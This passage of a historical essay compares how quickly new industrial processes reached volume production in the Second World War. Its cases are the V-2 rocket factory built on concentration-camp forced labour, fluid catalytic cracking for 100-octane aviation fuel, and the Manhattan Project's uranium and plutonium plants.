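The army had ordered a production plant at Peenemünde in November 1938, nearly four years before the missile flew. This was an extreme case of preparing to produce a weapon while still developing it. When war broke out, the army moved the deadline for a usable weapon up from 1943 to September 1941. Two months into the war, Hitler cut Peenemünde's monthly steel quota from 6,000 tons to 2,000, and the plant fell far behind schedule.

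Dornberger argued after the war that Hitler's lack of support delayed the V-2 by at least two years. In *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, the historian Neufeld checks this claim against the army's files and disagrees. He finds that the disputes over priority delayed development by only a few months and mainly slowed the factory, which would have been ready too early anyway. The long delays came from explosions on the test stands and from technology that was too new or too complicated.

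Neufeld's account is more convincing than Dornberger's, because Neufeld relies on documents from the time and Dornberger had a programme to defend. Those documents also show that Dornberger accepted deadlines he could not meet to protect the project.

### Moving underground

By April 1943 the Armaments Ministry planned to build 900 rockets a month at Peenemünde, Friedrichshafen in southern Germany and Wiener Neustadt in Austria. In July an official raised the target to 2,000, which everyone involved thought far too ambitious. The Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *Rocket Production is Moved from Peenemünde to Kohnstein Mountain* dates the start of serial production at all three sites to early summer 1943. Output cannot have been large, since Dornberger says that Peenemünde built only 250 V-2s in total, all of them experimental.

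Allied bombers hit Friedrichshafen in June and Wiener Neustadt on 13 August. On the night of 17 August about 600 British bombers attacked Peenemünde. By Dornberger's count they killed 735 people, most of them foreign construction workers. The bombers missed the wind tunnel and the main test stands, and the station was working full-time again after four weeks.

The search for an underground factory began before the raid. According to Margry's *Nordhausen* (1998), Hitler had decided in late July to give the V-2 programme a set of tunnels under the Kohnstein, a mountain near Nordhausen in central Germany where a state company stored fuel. After the raid he at first wanted to keep the three surface factories running too, but in early September he moved all production into the tunnels.

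A new company, Mittelwerk, ran the factory. On 19 October 1943 the army ordered 12,000 rockets from it at 40,000 marks each, to be delivered at 900 a month. At that rate the order would have taken just over 13 months.

Mittelwerk assembled its first three rockets on 1 January 1944, four months after the first prisoners arrived. That was quicker than the 18 months new American aircraft factories averaged, but most of the tunnels already existed, and the machines came from the three earlier sites. The company also saved time by housing prisoners in the tunnels instead of first building them a camp.

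### The prisoners

The rocket engineers asked for this labour themselves. Arthur Rudolph, the chief production engineer, recommended it in April 1943 after seeing camp prisoners at work in an aircraft factory, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville. Prisoners were working at Peenemünde by June, before the raid. After the war, many of the engineers claimed that they had no control over the decision. *Engineering Consent* (Petersen, 2005) shows that they had proposed it to the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps.

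The SS had sent 10,000 prisoners from the Buchenwald concentration camp to the Kohnstein by the end of 1943. They blasted rock, cleared it by hand and hauled in the machinery. Thousands slept in the tunnels next to the blasting, without clean water and with halved oil drums for toilets. By April 1944, some 17,500 prisoners had arrived and about 3,000 of them had died. The SS had sent another 3,000, too ill to work, to other camps, where nearly all died.

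Conditions became less deadly that spring, when the survivors moved out of the tunnels to Dora, a camp of huts. But the fumes in the gallery where prisoners painted the rockets killed them after about a month on average. In the last winter of the war, the food supply broke down and the death rate rose again.

Estimates of the number of deaths vary because they cover different groups:

- Neufeld, in *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor*, puts the dead at 20,000 to 25,000 of the 60,000 people sent to the whole Mittelbau camp system, which also dug tunnels for aircraft factories. He attributes at least 10,000 of these deaths to the V-2. Up to 10,000 more prisoners may have died on V-2 work elsewhere, but nobody has counted them.
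- Petersen gives a total of up to 20,000, which includes prisoners whom the SS gassed at other camps and about 1,500 who died when British bombers hit Nordhausen.
- Grigorieff, in *The Mittelwerk/Mittelbau/Camp Dora*, reports the historian André Sellier's figure of 26,500. About 11,000 of them died in April 1945, when the SS evacuated the camps.

The missile killed a little over 5,000 people on the Allied side. Even by the lowest estimate, twice as many people died making it.

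### Monthly output

The table shows Margry's monthly figures for Mittelwerk.

| Month | Rockets | Share of the planned 900 |
|---|---|---|
| January 1944 | 50 | 6% |
| February | 86 | 10% |
| March | 170 | 19% |
| April | 253 | 28% |
| May | 437 | 49% |
| June | 132 | 15% |
| July | 86 | 10% |
| August | 374 | 42% |
| September | 629 | 70% |
| October | 628 | 70% |
| November | 662 | 74% |
| December | 613 | 68% |
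| January 1945 | 690 | 77% |
| February | 617 | 69% |
| March | 362 | 40% |

Margry's monthly figures add up to 5,789 rockets, or 48 percent of the contract, although his text gives a total of "some 5,940". The online table *German V-Weapon* has the same figures for every month except March 1945, for which it lists 490, bringing its total to 5,917. Grigorieff's figure of 4,575 rockets from August 1944 to March 1945 equals the sum of Margry's figures for those months, so 5,789 is probably the better total. The rockets from Peenemünde would add 250 by Dornberger's count or 505 by the online table's.

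Output grew almost ninefold between January and May 1944, doubling about every 1.3 months from a very small start. The early figures also overstate what the factory completed, because until May the rockets left the tunnels without electrical systems. Mittelwerk sent them by train to a vehicle works near Berlin, which installed the wiring.

| Date | V-2 |
|---|---|
| First working device | 3 October 1942, the first successful launch |
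| Decision to mass-produce | 22 December 1942 |
| First production unit | 1 January 1944 at Mittelwerk |
| Design freeze | None |
| Volume | May 1944 |

The V-2 reached volume production 17 months after Hitler approved it, about as quickly as the Liberty ship. Output then collapsed for two months and passed half its peak again in August 1944, 20 months after approval. The V-2 took eight years to reach volume production if the count starts in 1936, when Dornberger set its requirements.

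### 60,000 design changes

Popular accounts often say the V-2 went through some 65,000 engineering changes. The nearest figure with a clear origin is "about 60,000", which Dornberger gave in a 1962 lecture. He cited a 1951 article by von Braun in a British journal, so the number comes from the two men who ran the programme.

Dornberger counted 60,000 changes that his engineers issued between the time they thought they were ready to freeze the design and the end of the war. He did not say when that period began, but if it was around the production decision of December 1942, they issued some 2,100 changes a month. A V-2 had about 20,000 components, so the total averages three changes per component. Many must have been tiny. The figure does not mean that workers altered each rocket 60,000 times or that the assembly line stopped that often.

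Production could continue through design changes because the factory did not depend on identical parts. Engineers at Peenemünde kept sending directives to Nordhausen, where prisoners in a drawing office updated the plans. The combustion chamber, fuel pumps and many of the valves had to suit one another, so engineers matched them for each rocket and test-fired every engine before final assembly. Parts from suppliers often did not fit, and many prisoners spent their days filing and remachining them. Fitting parts individually made changes easier to absorb than on Ford's bomber line, but it took a great deal of labour.

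Some of the changes simplified production. The engineers also adapted the design so that prisoners could assemble it, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville.

### Rockets that broke up in flight

The first three rockets from Mittelwerk had so many faults that the engineers at Peenemünde could not test-fire them as delivered. After more work, they launched one on 27 January 1944, and it exploded.

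The engineers had only recently discovered a worse problem, which was that many missiles were breaking up a few kilometres above the ground. Until the British raid on Peenemünde in August 1943, they had fired missiles over the Baltic and located each impact from a patch of dye on the water, which they took to mean that the missile had come down whole. After the raid, the army moved its test launches to Blizna, in occupied Poland, where the missiles flew over land and the engineers could see them breaking up.

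Dornberger describes what happened to the missiles from the first production series:

| Result | Share of rockets |
|---|---|
| Engine failed just after launch and the rocket fell back | 10% |
| Exploded while climbing | 20% |
| Exploded three to five kilometres above the ground at the end of the flight | 40% |
| Came down whole | 30% |

The last row shows the missiles left after the failures. Margry writes that only 10 to 20 percent hit the target area, which is consistent with that row because a missile could land intact and still miss.

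The engineers had no equipment for transmitting measurements from a missile in flight until the end of 1943, and even then they could measure only a few points. The readings usually showed what had happened after the first fault. So they fired more rockets, up to ten a day, partly to train troops. They eventually found that vibration was loosening the fuel-pipe fittings and opening an electrical relay. They also found a weak spot in the skin near the nose. As the missile fell back into the atmosphere, friction heated the skin to about 600°C. It fluttered and burst, and the air that rushed in tore the missile apart.

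Glass-wool insulation between the fuel tank and the skin halved the number of premature explosions from May 1944, according to Margry. A riveted cuff around the weak section also helped, but Dornberger says the engineers understood the cause only in the last months of the war. By then, troops had been firing the rocket at Paris and London since September 1944. Because it might still break up, they had to use a fuse that the shock of a breakup would not set off, so the warhead usually buried itself before exploding.

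Dornberger counts 3,745 successful launches between September 1944 and March 1945, including 580 for tests and training. That is about 2,000 fewer than the number of rockets Mittelwerk built. The difference includes test launches before September, rockets that failed on the pad, and rockets that the army scrapped or never fired, so waste was at most about 35 percent of production. This figure excludes rework, which every rocket needed to some degree.

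### Forced labour, sabotage and the figures

Prisoners sabotaged some of the rockets, but nobody can say how many. A bad weld could be sabotage, a starving prisoner's mistake or the result of an unfinished drawing. The SS treated any negligence as sabotage, so the number of prisoners it punished does not show how much sabotage took place. One day, probably in March 1945, guards hanged about 50 prisoners from a crane in one of the galleries and made the others watch.

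Because V-2 production relied on forced labour, the failure rate cannot show how hard the rocket was to build well. Willing workers might have made fewer faulty rockets, but they would also have needed housing, food and wages. The price of 40,000 marks leaves out most of what the rocket cost, and any fall in labour hours per rocket reflects coercion as well as learning. The speed at which production grew is no guide to how fast a factory with free workers could have increased it.

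### What held output back

The relocation delayed the start of assembly by four months, from September 1943, when Peenemünde had planned to start its production line, to January 1944, when Mittelwerk started. But rockets built in the autumn of 1943 would have had the same weak skin, and the engineers had only just begun to see the break-ups, so the move delayed the usable weapon by less than four months.

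V-2 production collapsed in the summer of 1944 because Hitler cut it to 150 rockets a month in mid-June. He wanted to free workers and materials for jet fighters and the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that carried a bomb. If output had stayed at its May level, Mittelwerk would have made about 650 more rockets in June and July.

From September, output stayed at around 640 a month, well short of the target of 900. The factory had given up 20 galleries in April to Junkers, which made jet engines there, and four more in August for V-1 production, leaving 22. Parts came from firms all over Germany while Allied bombing disrupted industry and transport. Lack of space and poor supply probably both kept output below the target, but the monthly figures don't show how much each contributed.

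A fuel shortage is a less likely cause. Troops launched about 140 rockets a week from November 1944 to January 1945, or roughly 610 a month, while Mittelwerk made about 655 a month. If alcohol or liquid oxygen had been in very short supply, far more rockets would have gone unfired.

Output rose fastest while the engineers were still looking for the cause of the break-ups, so design changes did not stop the assembly line. But the unfinished design limited the supply of working rockets more than the move or the shortage of parts did. Mittelwerk had assembled 996 rockets by the end of May 1944, yet the army did not fire a V-2 in action until September, 23 months after the first successful launch.

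## Fluid catalytic cracking and 100-octane aviation fuel

American oil refineries made 100-octane aviation gasoline by old and new processes at the same time. This allows a cleaner test of the effect of novelty than comparing penicillin with Liberty ships, which differ in many other ways. The old and new plants supplied the same customer, competed for the same steel, and contributed to the same blend.

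### Octane, cracking and alkylation

A piston engine gives more power if it squeezes the fuel and air harder before the spark, but some fuels then ignite too early, a problem called knocking. The octane number measures how well a fuel resists knocking. Pure isooctane scores 100, and heptane, which knocks in almost any engine, scores 0. In mid-1940 the Royal Air Force switched its fighters from 87-octane fuel to 100-octane fuel from the United States, according to Invention & Technology's *The Wizard Of Octane*.

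Refiners can boil some gasoline out of crude oil, but many of the remaining molecules are too long to be gasoline. Cracking breaks them into shorter ones. From 1913 refiners did this with heat and pressure alone. Catalytic cracking passes hot oil vapour over a catalyst, a solid such as treated clay that speeds up the reaction without being used up. This process made gasoline with an octane number of about 80 when most refineries made 60-octane gasoline.

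Alkylation does roughly the reverse of cracking. It joins small molecules, including the butylene gas that cracking gives off, into branched gasoline molecules that resist knocking very well. *Petroleum-Refining Methods Available For Wartime Demands* (Thornton and Dickerman, 1942) lists three ingredients of 100-octane fuel: alkylate, the product of alkylation; isopentane, a light liquid; and base stock, which is good ordinary gasoline. Refiners also added tetraethyl lead. A cracking plant could therefore supply base stock, and butylene for the alkylate, but not the finished fuel.

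### Houdry's fixed bed

The French engineer Eugène Houdry found a suitable clay catalyst in 1927. Cracking coats the catalyst with carbon, which soon stops it working, so Houdry burned the carbon off with air. In his plants the catalyst stayed in fixed vessels, and valves switched each vessel through a 30-minute cycle: 10 minutes of cracking, 5 to clear out the oil vapour, 10 to burn off the carbon and 5 to clear out the burnt gas. Each vessel made gasoline only a third of the time, so refiners ran three in rotation. Molten salt carried the heat from the burning to where the plant needed it.

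Avidan, Edwards and Owen (1990), in *Innovative Improvements Highlight FCC's Past and Future*, date the first commercial catalytic cracking unit to April 1936, at Paulsboro, New Jersey. By 1940 there were 14 plants that together could process 140,000 barrels of oil a day.

### A powder that flows like water

Standard Oil of New Jersey wanted to use catalytic cracking without paying Houdry's fees. Houdry had asked the company for $50 million, according to a conference talk reported by Blume (2017) in *IRPC Americas '17*. In October 1938 Standard Oil and three other firms set up a research group, Catalytic Research Associates, to find a process his patents did not cover. Four more firms joined later.

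The group wanted to keep the oil flowing and move the catalyst instead. Warren Lewis and Edwin Gilliland, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that a fine powder might behave like a liquid if gas blew through it slowly. Reichle (1992), in *Fluid Catalytic Cracking Hits 50 Year Mark on the Run*, describes how Standard Oil used this idea. Hot powder meets oil vapour in a reactor and cracks it. The powder then passes to a regenerator, where air burns off the carbon left by cracking and reheats the powder for reuse. A tall pipe full of powder, called a standpipe, builds enough pressure at its foot to keep the powder moving, as a water tower does for water.

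Standard Oil had been running a 100-barrel-a-day pilot plant with powdered catalyst at Baton Rouge, Louisiana, since December 1939. The chemistry worked, but the mechanical screw pump failed because the powder clumped and lost its strength. In late April 1940 the engineers tried a standpipe and a jet of air in place of the pump. On 9 May the board approved money for a commercial plant, when its only evidence was a faulty pilot plant and one promising test.

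The engineers shut down the pilot plant on 19 June, and the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg had a new design three days later. The rebuilt plant was cracking oil in August and ran almost continuously until June 1941.

### Building the first unit

Construction of the full-size plant began on 16 September 1940, a month after the rebuilt pilot plant began running steadily. Designers had first drawn long pipe reactors, then switched to the standpipe system, and they continued to incorporate pilot results during construction. The plant was 19 storeys high, contained 6,000 tons of steel and 85 miles of pipe, and was complete on 1 May 1942.

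The plant had only minor problems at start-up. An electrical device that removed dust from the chimney gases burned out on 14 May, and the operators shut the plant down to repair it. They first fed in oil at 2:25 a.m. on 25 May. By 3 June the plant was processing 16,600 barrels a day, 28 percent above its design capacity, and its yields matched those of the pilot plant. Standard Oil then made a second run under similar conditions and converted the plant to aviation gasoline by late August.

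The jump from 100 barrels a day to about 13,000 was large for a process nobody had used before. But the pilot plant at Baton Rouge did nearly everything the big plant would do, including circulating the powder, so most of the faults turned up when they were still cheap to fix. The V-2's engineers, by comparison, had no way to test a whole flight on a small scale.

### The better design that came too late

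In the first design, Model I, gas blew the catalyst powder up through the reactor and out at the top with the gasoline vapour, so separators had to catch all the powder. By mid-1941 the engineers knew that in a tall enough vessel, with slower gas, most of the powder would stay in a dense layer at the bottom and could drain out there. This became Model II, which was more efficient and took less steel to build, according to tce's *Chemengers Who Changed the World* (2010).

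The pilot plant first ran with the new design on 3 September 1941. By then builders had been working on the Baton Rouge plant for almost a year, and switching would have meant changing its reactor, its regenerator and much of the pipework between them. This is probably why Standard Oil kept the old design there. It also kept the old design at two sister plants in Bayway, New Jersey, and Baytown, Texas. Every later wartime unit used the new design, known as Model II.

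The company also committed itself to Model II without waiting for the pilot plant. Designers were already drawing it in May 1941, and Standard Oil had five such units under way before the first Model I had cracked any oil. Gilliland recalled that 32 fluid plants were under construction by then. In June 1942 Standard Oil put the number at 30 and their cost at more than $100 million. The first plant had cost $3.8 million. If that plant had failed, the industry would have had to rebuild or abandon about 30 others, so this was concurrency on a bigger scale than the War Production Board's bet on two kinds of penicillin plant.

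### Fluid units, 1942 to 1945

| Date | Units running | Capacity (barrels of oil a day) |
|---|---|---|
| End of May 1942 | 1 | 13,000 |
| End of June 1943 | 4 | 56,000 |
| End of September 1943 | At least 5 | At least 73,000 |
| August 1945 | 34 | More than 500,000 |

The 1943 rows are based on start-up dates for individual units and assume that Bayway and Baytown were running by June 1943 and were as large as the first plant. The first Model II unit started at Baton Rouge on 25 June 1943, so at most three fluid units, all Model I, were running before then. The other 31 followed quickly. Miller (1945) reports in *Review of Refinery Engineering for 1943*, which covers 1944 despite its title, that all but two or three of the refinery projects planned before 1944 were complete by the end of 1944. Nearly all the fluid units were probably running by then.

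### Output of 100-octane fuel

The National Petroleum Council, a body of oil executives that advised the US government, used the files of the Petroleum Administration for War, the wartime oil agency. Its *Interim Report of July 10, 1947* (1947) calculates that in early 1945 refineries could have made about 255,000 barrels a day of a grade above 100-octane. It equates this with about half of their 100-octane output, which implies an output of roughly 510,000 barrels a day. The other figures in the table are less official and come from Miller's yearly reviews for the mining and petroleum engineers' institute and from Invention & Technology.

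| Period | US 100-octane output (barrels a day) |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 40,000 |
| December 1941 | 44,000 (capacity) |
| 1943 | 200,000 |
| About 1 July 1944 | 400,000 |
| End of 1944 | Over 500,000 |
| Early 1945 | About 510,000 |
| August 1945 | 525,000 |

*Invention & Technology* gives 373,000 barrels a day for 1944 and calls it the peak. That figure is probably the average for the year, since output was about 400,000 at midsummer and still rising. The August 1945 figure is from Miller (1946), in *Review of Refinery Engineering for 1945*.

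From Pearl Harbor to July 1944, output of 100-octane fuel doubled about every 10 months, a little slower than aircraft production grew at its fastest. Output passed about 262,000 barrels a day, half its peak, around the end of 1943.

### Which processes supplied the growth

A cracking plant's capacity is measured by the oil it takes in, not the fuel it produces. When the first Baton Rouge unit ran for aviation gasoline, it turned 25.7 percent of its oil into aviation base stock. Applying that yield to every catalytic cracker in the country gives a rough breakdown of peak output by type of cracker. The third type in the table, the moving-bed cracker, was developed from Houdry's process and used a bucket elevator to carry catalyst beads between the reactor and a kiln.

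| Source | Oil processed (barrels a day) | Fuel supplied (barrels a day) | Share of 525,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid units | 500,000 | 129,000 | 24% |
| Moving-bed units | 300,000 | 77,000 | 15% |
| Houdry fixed-bed units | 140,000 | 36,000 | 7% |
| Alkylate, isopentane, other base stock and additives | | 283,000 | 54% |

The three capacities add up to 940,000 barrels a day, matching the wartime total that Blume reports. The yields are much less certain, because Houdry plants may have done better or worse than Baton Rouge and some crackers spent part of their time making raw material for synthetic rubber. The table also understates fluid cracking's contribution, because crackers supplied butylene for the alkylate in the last row. Still, fluid units alone cannot explain most of the growth. The claim in tce that fluid cracking raised American production of aviation fuel by 6,000 percent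 must be wrong, since output from all sources rose only about twelvefold.

The last row cannot be reliably split further, but it includes several changes that needed little or no new plant. The authorities raised the limit on lead, which let refiners use poorer base stock. Refiners switched equipment from car gasoline to aviation gasoline. During 1943 and 1944 they also blended in toluene, which has a high octane number, whenever the explosives factories had enough of it. According to Time, only 15 of the country's 435 refineries made aviation fuel in 1941. A later wartime report in the magazine put the number of plants producing 100-octane at 450, which must include many that made only ingredients. At most 34 of the 450 were fluid crackers.

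The old methods mattered most early on. Until late June 1943 there were at most three fluid units. Even if all three had run at 18,500 barrels a day, the best rate the first one reached in 1942, they would have supplied about 14,000 barrels of base stock a day, or 7 percent of average output in 1943. The fivefold rise from 1941 to 1943 therefore came almost entirely from alkylation, blending, converted refineries and Houdry's plants. The fluid and moving-bed units mostly arrived in time for the second increase, from late 1943 to the end of 1944.

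Miller (1942) notes in *Review of Refinery Engineering for 1941* that 100-octane fuel itself had been a laboratory curiosity a few years earlier, so "old" is relative here.

### Did Houdry plants make 90 percent of aviation gasoline?

The Science History Institute states that Houdry plants produced 90 percent of aviation gasoline in the first two years of the Second World War (September 1939 to September 1941). That figure is almost certainly too high. In 1942, Thornton and Dickerman described catalytic cracking as only then becoming the major source of base stock, which was one of the fuel's three ingredients.

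Invention & Technology makes a narrower claim. It credits Houdry's equipment with 90 percent of the *catalytically cracked* aviation fuel in the first two years after the United States entered the war. This is close to the truth, because hardly any other catalytic crackers were running for most of that time. If Bayway and Baytown started around the beginning of 1943, Houdry plants had about 90 percent of catalytic cracking capacity from Pearl Harbor to June 1943. Over the full two years, which include the arrival of the first Model II units, Houdry's share was no more than about 85 percent. The broader claim probably came from repeating the narrower one without the words "catalytically cracked".

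### Steel, contracts and patents

Houdry's process already worked, but the industry could not simply build more units, partly because they used compressors from Switzerland that American builders could no longer obtain by 1942. Fluid units also needed less steel and piping and fewer valves than fixed-bed units, which was a major advantage when refiners were competing with shipyards for steel. In 1941 Time had already warned that even refineries making aviation fuel would have trouble getting steel and machinery.

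Wartime planners chose fluid cracking because builders could put up many plants, not for lower running costs. *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology* finds that in 1942 the process was no more profitable to operate than existing ones, and that its great gains came over the next fifty years.

Government money removed much of the commercial risk. At the start of 1942 the programme was to raise capacity from 50,000 to over 150,000 barrels a day for $150 million, according to the *Review of Refining Engineering for 1942*. The *Review of Refinery Engineering for 1943* estimates that $900 million was going into 100-octane and related plant. Private companies financed most of the refinery building in those two years, but the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the federal lending agency, financed a substantial part. Mackey explains in *Cheyenne's 100-Octane Plant* that companies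 also needed exemptions from antitrust law before they could coordinate their refineries and pool supplies.

Houdry's patents led Standard Oil and its partners to look for another process. Avidan and colleagues doubt that his fees were unreasonable, and point out that Standard Oil later charged the same for fluid cracking. Once the partners had a process, their agreement let Kellogg and Universal Oil Products license it widely, and 20 companies had fluid units by the end of the war. A single firm that kept the process to itself would probably have built fewer units.

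### The old process and the new one

| Date | Houdry fixed bed | Fluid cracking |
|---|---|---|
| First working device | 1927 | December 1939 with a screw pump; August 1940 with standpipes |
| Decision to mass-produce | December 1935, when the oil company Socony-Vacuum committed $5.4 million | 9 May 1940 |
| First production unit | April 1936 | 25 May 1942 |
| Design freeze | None | By mid-1941 for Model I; later units used Model II |
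| Volume | 1939 or 1940 | Between late 1943 and the end of 1944 |

These volume dates are based on plant capacity, since nobody seems to have recorded monthly output by process. By this measure, fluid cracking took about three and a half to four and a half years to go from decision to volume production, and Houdry's process took three to five. Fluid cracking was no slower than Houdry's process had been when it was new, and it eventually reached more than three times the capacity.

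The comparison makes fluid cracking look a little better than it should, because Houdry built his plants during the Depression, when the market for high-octane fuel was small, and without government loans. His work had also shown that catalytic cracking was profitable and that air could clean the catalyst, so Standard Oil's engineers only had to invent a new way of handling the catalyst. Even so, they and their partners spent about 5 million hours on research, development and engineering for the process.

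## Uranium and plutonium plants of the Manhattan Project

American refiners had some 30 fluid cracking plants under way before the first had run, but their engineers could watch a pilot plant. The managers of the Manhattan Project had less evidence to work from when they decided in November 1942 to build full-size plants for three processes. One process had not yet produced any of the material a bomb needed, and another depended on a nuclear chain reaction that nobody had yet achieved.

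An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and behaves chemically just like the rest, so a plant can separate it only by its slightly lower weight. Plutonium forms when uranium spends time in a nuclear reactor, and workers must then extract it by remote control because the uranium comes out intensely radioactive. The project built three uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and a plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State:

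- Y-12 used electromagnetic separation. A magnet bends the path of a lighter atom more than that of a heavier one, so the two kinds land in different collectors.
- K-25 used gaseous diffusion. Pumps push a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, and the lighter molecules get through slightly more readily.
- S-50 used thermal diffusion. A liquid uranium compound sits between a hot wall and a cold one, and the lighter form tends to gather near the hot wall.
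- Hanford had reactors that turned some of their uranium into plutonium, and chemical plants that extracted it.

The published record has too few output figures to date volume production in the usual way. The first official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), appeared just after the bombings, and security rules kept many technical details out of it, as Smyth explains in the chapter on Y-12 (*Chapter XI. Electromagnetic Separation Of Uranium Isotopes*, online at Nuclear Weapon Archive). The army also wanted a few bombs rather than a steady monthly supply. The last of the five dates is therefore when there was first enough material for a weapon.

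### Why the project built several routes

In 1940 physicists knew that uranium atoms could split and release energy, but equally able physicists made conflicting predictions about the details. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes Smyth's recollection that the subject was still more an art than a science. By early 1942 teams at several universities were working on rival processes. The army's official history, published by the Office of the Chief of Military History (1985), calls this stage "the nuclear steeplechase".

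According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history written for the US Department of Energy, the scientists in charge compared four competing processes in May 1942, could not identify a front-runner and recommended pushing all of them towards production. In September the army gave command to Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Groves told the scientists that a wrong decision was better than none, and that time mattered more than money. In November the project's managers dropped one process, the gas centrifuge, and sent the other three straight to full scale.

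All three methods of making bomb material had serious weaknesses. Ernest Lawrence's magnets at Berkeley had enriched uranium, raising its share of uranium-235 above the natural level, but only in tiny amounts. Gaseous diffusion rested on well-understood theory, but nobody could make a good enough barrier. Chemists had seen pure plutonium only in microscopic quantities. When Groves asked the chemical company DuPont to build the plutonium works, its managers replied that mass production by 1945 was the best case, and unlikely.

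Groves ordered one last review, led by Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer who had helped invent the fluidised-powder process used in the new oil refineries. Lewis's committee ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that Lawrence's electromagnetic method could ever make enough uranium to matter. James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the programme, wanted to keep Lawrence's method because it was the only one that might produce enough uranium for a bomb in 1944. They compromised on an electromagnetic plant, Y-12, that was smaller than Lawrence wanted. Lewis and Conant were both partly right, since Y-12 was the first plant to deliver enriched uranium but could not make enough on its own.

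The bomb project later became a standard example of running several approaches in parallel. The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that when nobody knows enough to choose a design and there is no time to try them one after another, a sponsor should start several and drop the weaker ones as estimates improve. Lenfle points out that the Manhattan Project's managers instead combined routes, and added a new one late, rather than choosing one. Nelson's argument also assumed that preliminary studies were cheap, whereas Groves took three routes to full-size plants, two of which cost about half a billion dollars each.

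### Y-12 and its magnets

Stone & Webster, the engineering firm building Y-12, broke ground on 18 February 1943, a month before the designers settled the plan. Groves had demanded that the first "racetrack", an oval of magnets and vacuum tanks, be running by 1 July. Copper was so scarce that the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets. Shortages of valves, generators and other electrical equipment threatened the deadline even more.

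In July 1943 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, warned that a weapon would need three times as much material as earlier estimates had suggested. In response, Groves changed the settled plan and doubled the size of the Y-12 complex. Lawrence's laboratory kept improving the equipment, and Groves allowed some of the changes in tracks that were still under construction.

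The first track started in October, three months late. Tanks leaked and shifted out of line, welds failed, and operators made frequent mistakes. The worst fault was that rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. On 15 December Groves shut the track down and sent the coils back to their manufacturer, Allis-Chalmers, for cleaning. A second track started in mid-January 1944 and also broke down often. The first four tracks did not run together until April, four months behind schedule.

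Those four months were lost to all the early faults together, so the magnets alone account for somewhat less. Gosling blames the lack of a pilot plant, and a smaller version would probably have exposed the dirty oil and bad welds. But DuPont needed nine months to build and start a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge. If Y-12's builders had waited that long for their own pilot plant, they would have lost more time than they lost to the faults.

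By the end of February 1944 the second track at Y-12 had made about 200 grams of partly enriched uranium, enough to send samples to Los Alamos and feed the first of the smaller tracks that completed the enrichment, but far less than the planners needed. The smaller tracks opened in March and worked so poorly that engineers had to redesign the equipment. The plant's contractor hired almost 5,000 operators and maintenance workers in the second half of 1943, and by the spring of 1945 the plant needed almost 22,000 people.

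### K-25, a plant without a barrier

Contractors began preparing the site of K-25's power station in June 1943 and started on the main plant in September. The plant consisted of 50 four-storey buildings arranged in a U half a mile long. All of them were built to hold barriers, which nobody could yet make to a sufficient quality.

When the project's managers approved K-25, nickel was the leading candidate for its barrier, but they seriously doubted that a reliable nickel barrier would be available in quantity before the war ended. The length of the search still surprised them. In late summer 1943 they cut the troublesome upper part of the plant and planned for K-25 to supply partly enriched uranium to Y-12. In early 1944 they had to lower their expectations again, because the plant would enrich its uranium only slightly. This forced engineers to rework the tanks at Y-12 as well.

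With so much money already committed, Groves ordered a crash programme to make barriers in the first half of 1944. The manufacturers could not raise the quality enough, so the plan was to make so many barriers that the small share meeting the specification would be enough to fill the plant. That summer, K-25 still looked likely to become what Gosling calls "an expensive white elephant". By winter it had its barriers and was going through final leak tests, and by March 1945 the operator had solved most of the plant's problems.

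The delay to K-25 is hard to measure because Gosling gives no date by which the plant would have run if the barrier had been ready. It was at most about a year, the time between the start of the crash programme and the plant's startup, since builders still had plenty of other work to finish during that year. K-25 took 18 months from the start of its main buildings to a working plant, the same as an average new aircraft factory took to complete its first acceptable plane. The barrier crisis therefore did not make K-25 exceptionally slow by wartime standards, but it did result in a plant that did much less than the one the managers had approved.

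### Hanford's spare capacity

DuPont agreed to build the plutonium plant for its costs plus one dollar, partly because people still accused it of profiteering from the First World War. It chose the cooling system in February 1943, replacing the design it had preferred with one from the Chicago laboratory where the physicist Enrico Fermi had run the first reactor. Work began in August on the water plant for the first of three large reactors. The site covered about half a million acres, and by the summer of 1944 some 50,000 people lived there.

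Of the three original routes, only Hanford's had a pilot plant. This was the Oak Ridge reactor, which started on 4 November 1943 with a small chemical separation plant beside it. Gosling describes the reactor, although he also writes that the project eliminated the pilot stage entirely. Chemists at Oak Ridge discovered that a later step of the process chosen for Hanford would not work, and DuPont switched to another process in time. The pilot reactor was less useful as a test for the large ones because it was cooled by air rather than water and ran at lower power.

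Hanford's first reactor started just after midnight on 27 September 1944, at a higher power than any chain reaction before it. After about three hours the power began to fall, and on the evening of the 28th the reactor stopped altogether. By the next morning it had started again by itself, then faded as before. Nobody at Hanford could explain this at first. The cause was xenon, a gas that forms as uranium atoms split and absorbs the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. Enough xenon had built up to stop the reaction, which could resume once the xenon decayed.

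DuPont's engineers had given the reactor many more fuel tubes than the physicists' calculations required, and some of the scientists had complained that the company was being too cautious. Filling the spare tubes produced enough neutrons to overcome the xenon. DuPont had not predicted the xenon problem, but the spare tubes gave it a margin for unforeseen faults. They had to be built in from the start, because radiation made many parts of the reactor impossible to reach once it had run.

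Operators removed the first irradiated uranium on 25 December, and Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium on 2 February 1945. The loss of reactivity therefore delayed production by less than three months, and probably by much less, because the uranium had to spend some weeks in the reactor anyway and the first chemical separation building was not complete until December. DuPont had stopped work on the separation buildings in the summer of 1943 because it was short of workers and final drawings, and it put everyone it had on the first reactor. At the end of 1943, the separation plants were still two huge holes in the ground.

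### S-50, built in months

The government's uranium committee decided in 1940 that thermal diffusion was not worth pursuing. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the navy, kept developing it, and in January 1944 the navy began building a small plant for him in Philadelphia. Groves knew little about this because President Roosevelt had told the army to keep the navy out of the bomb project.

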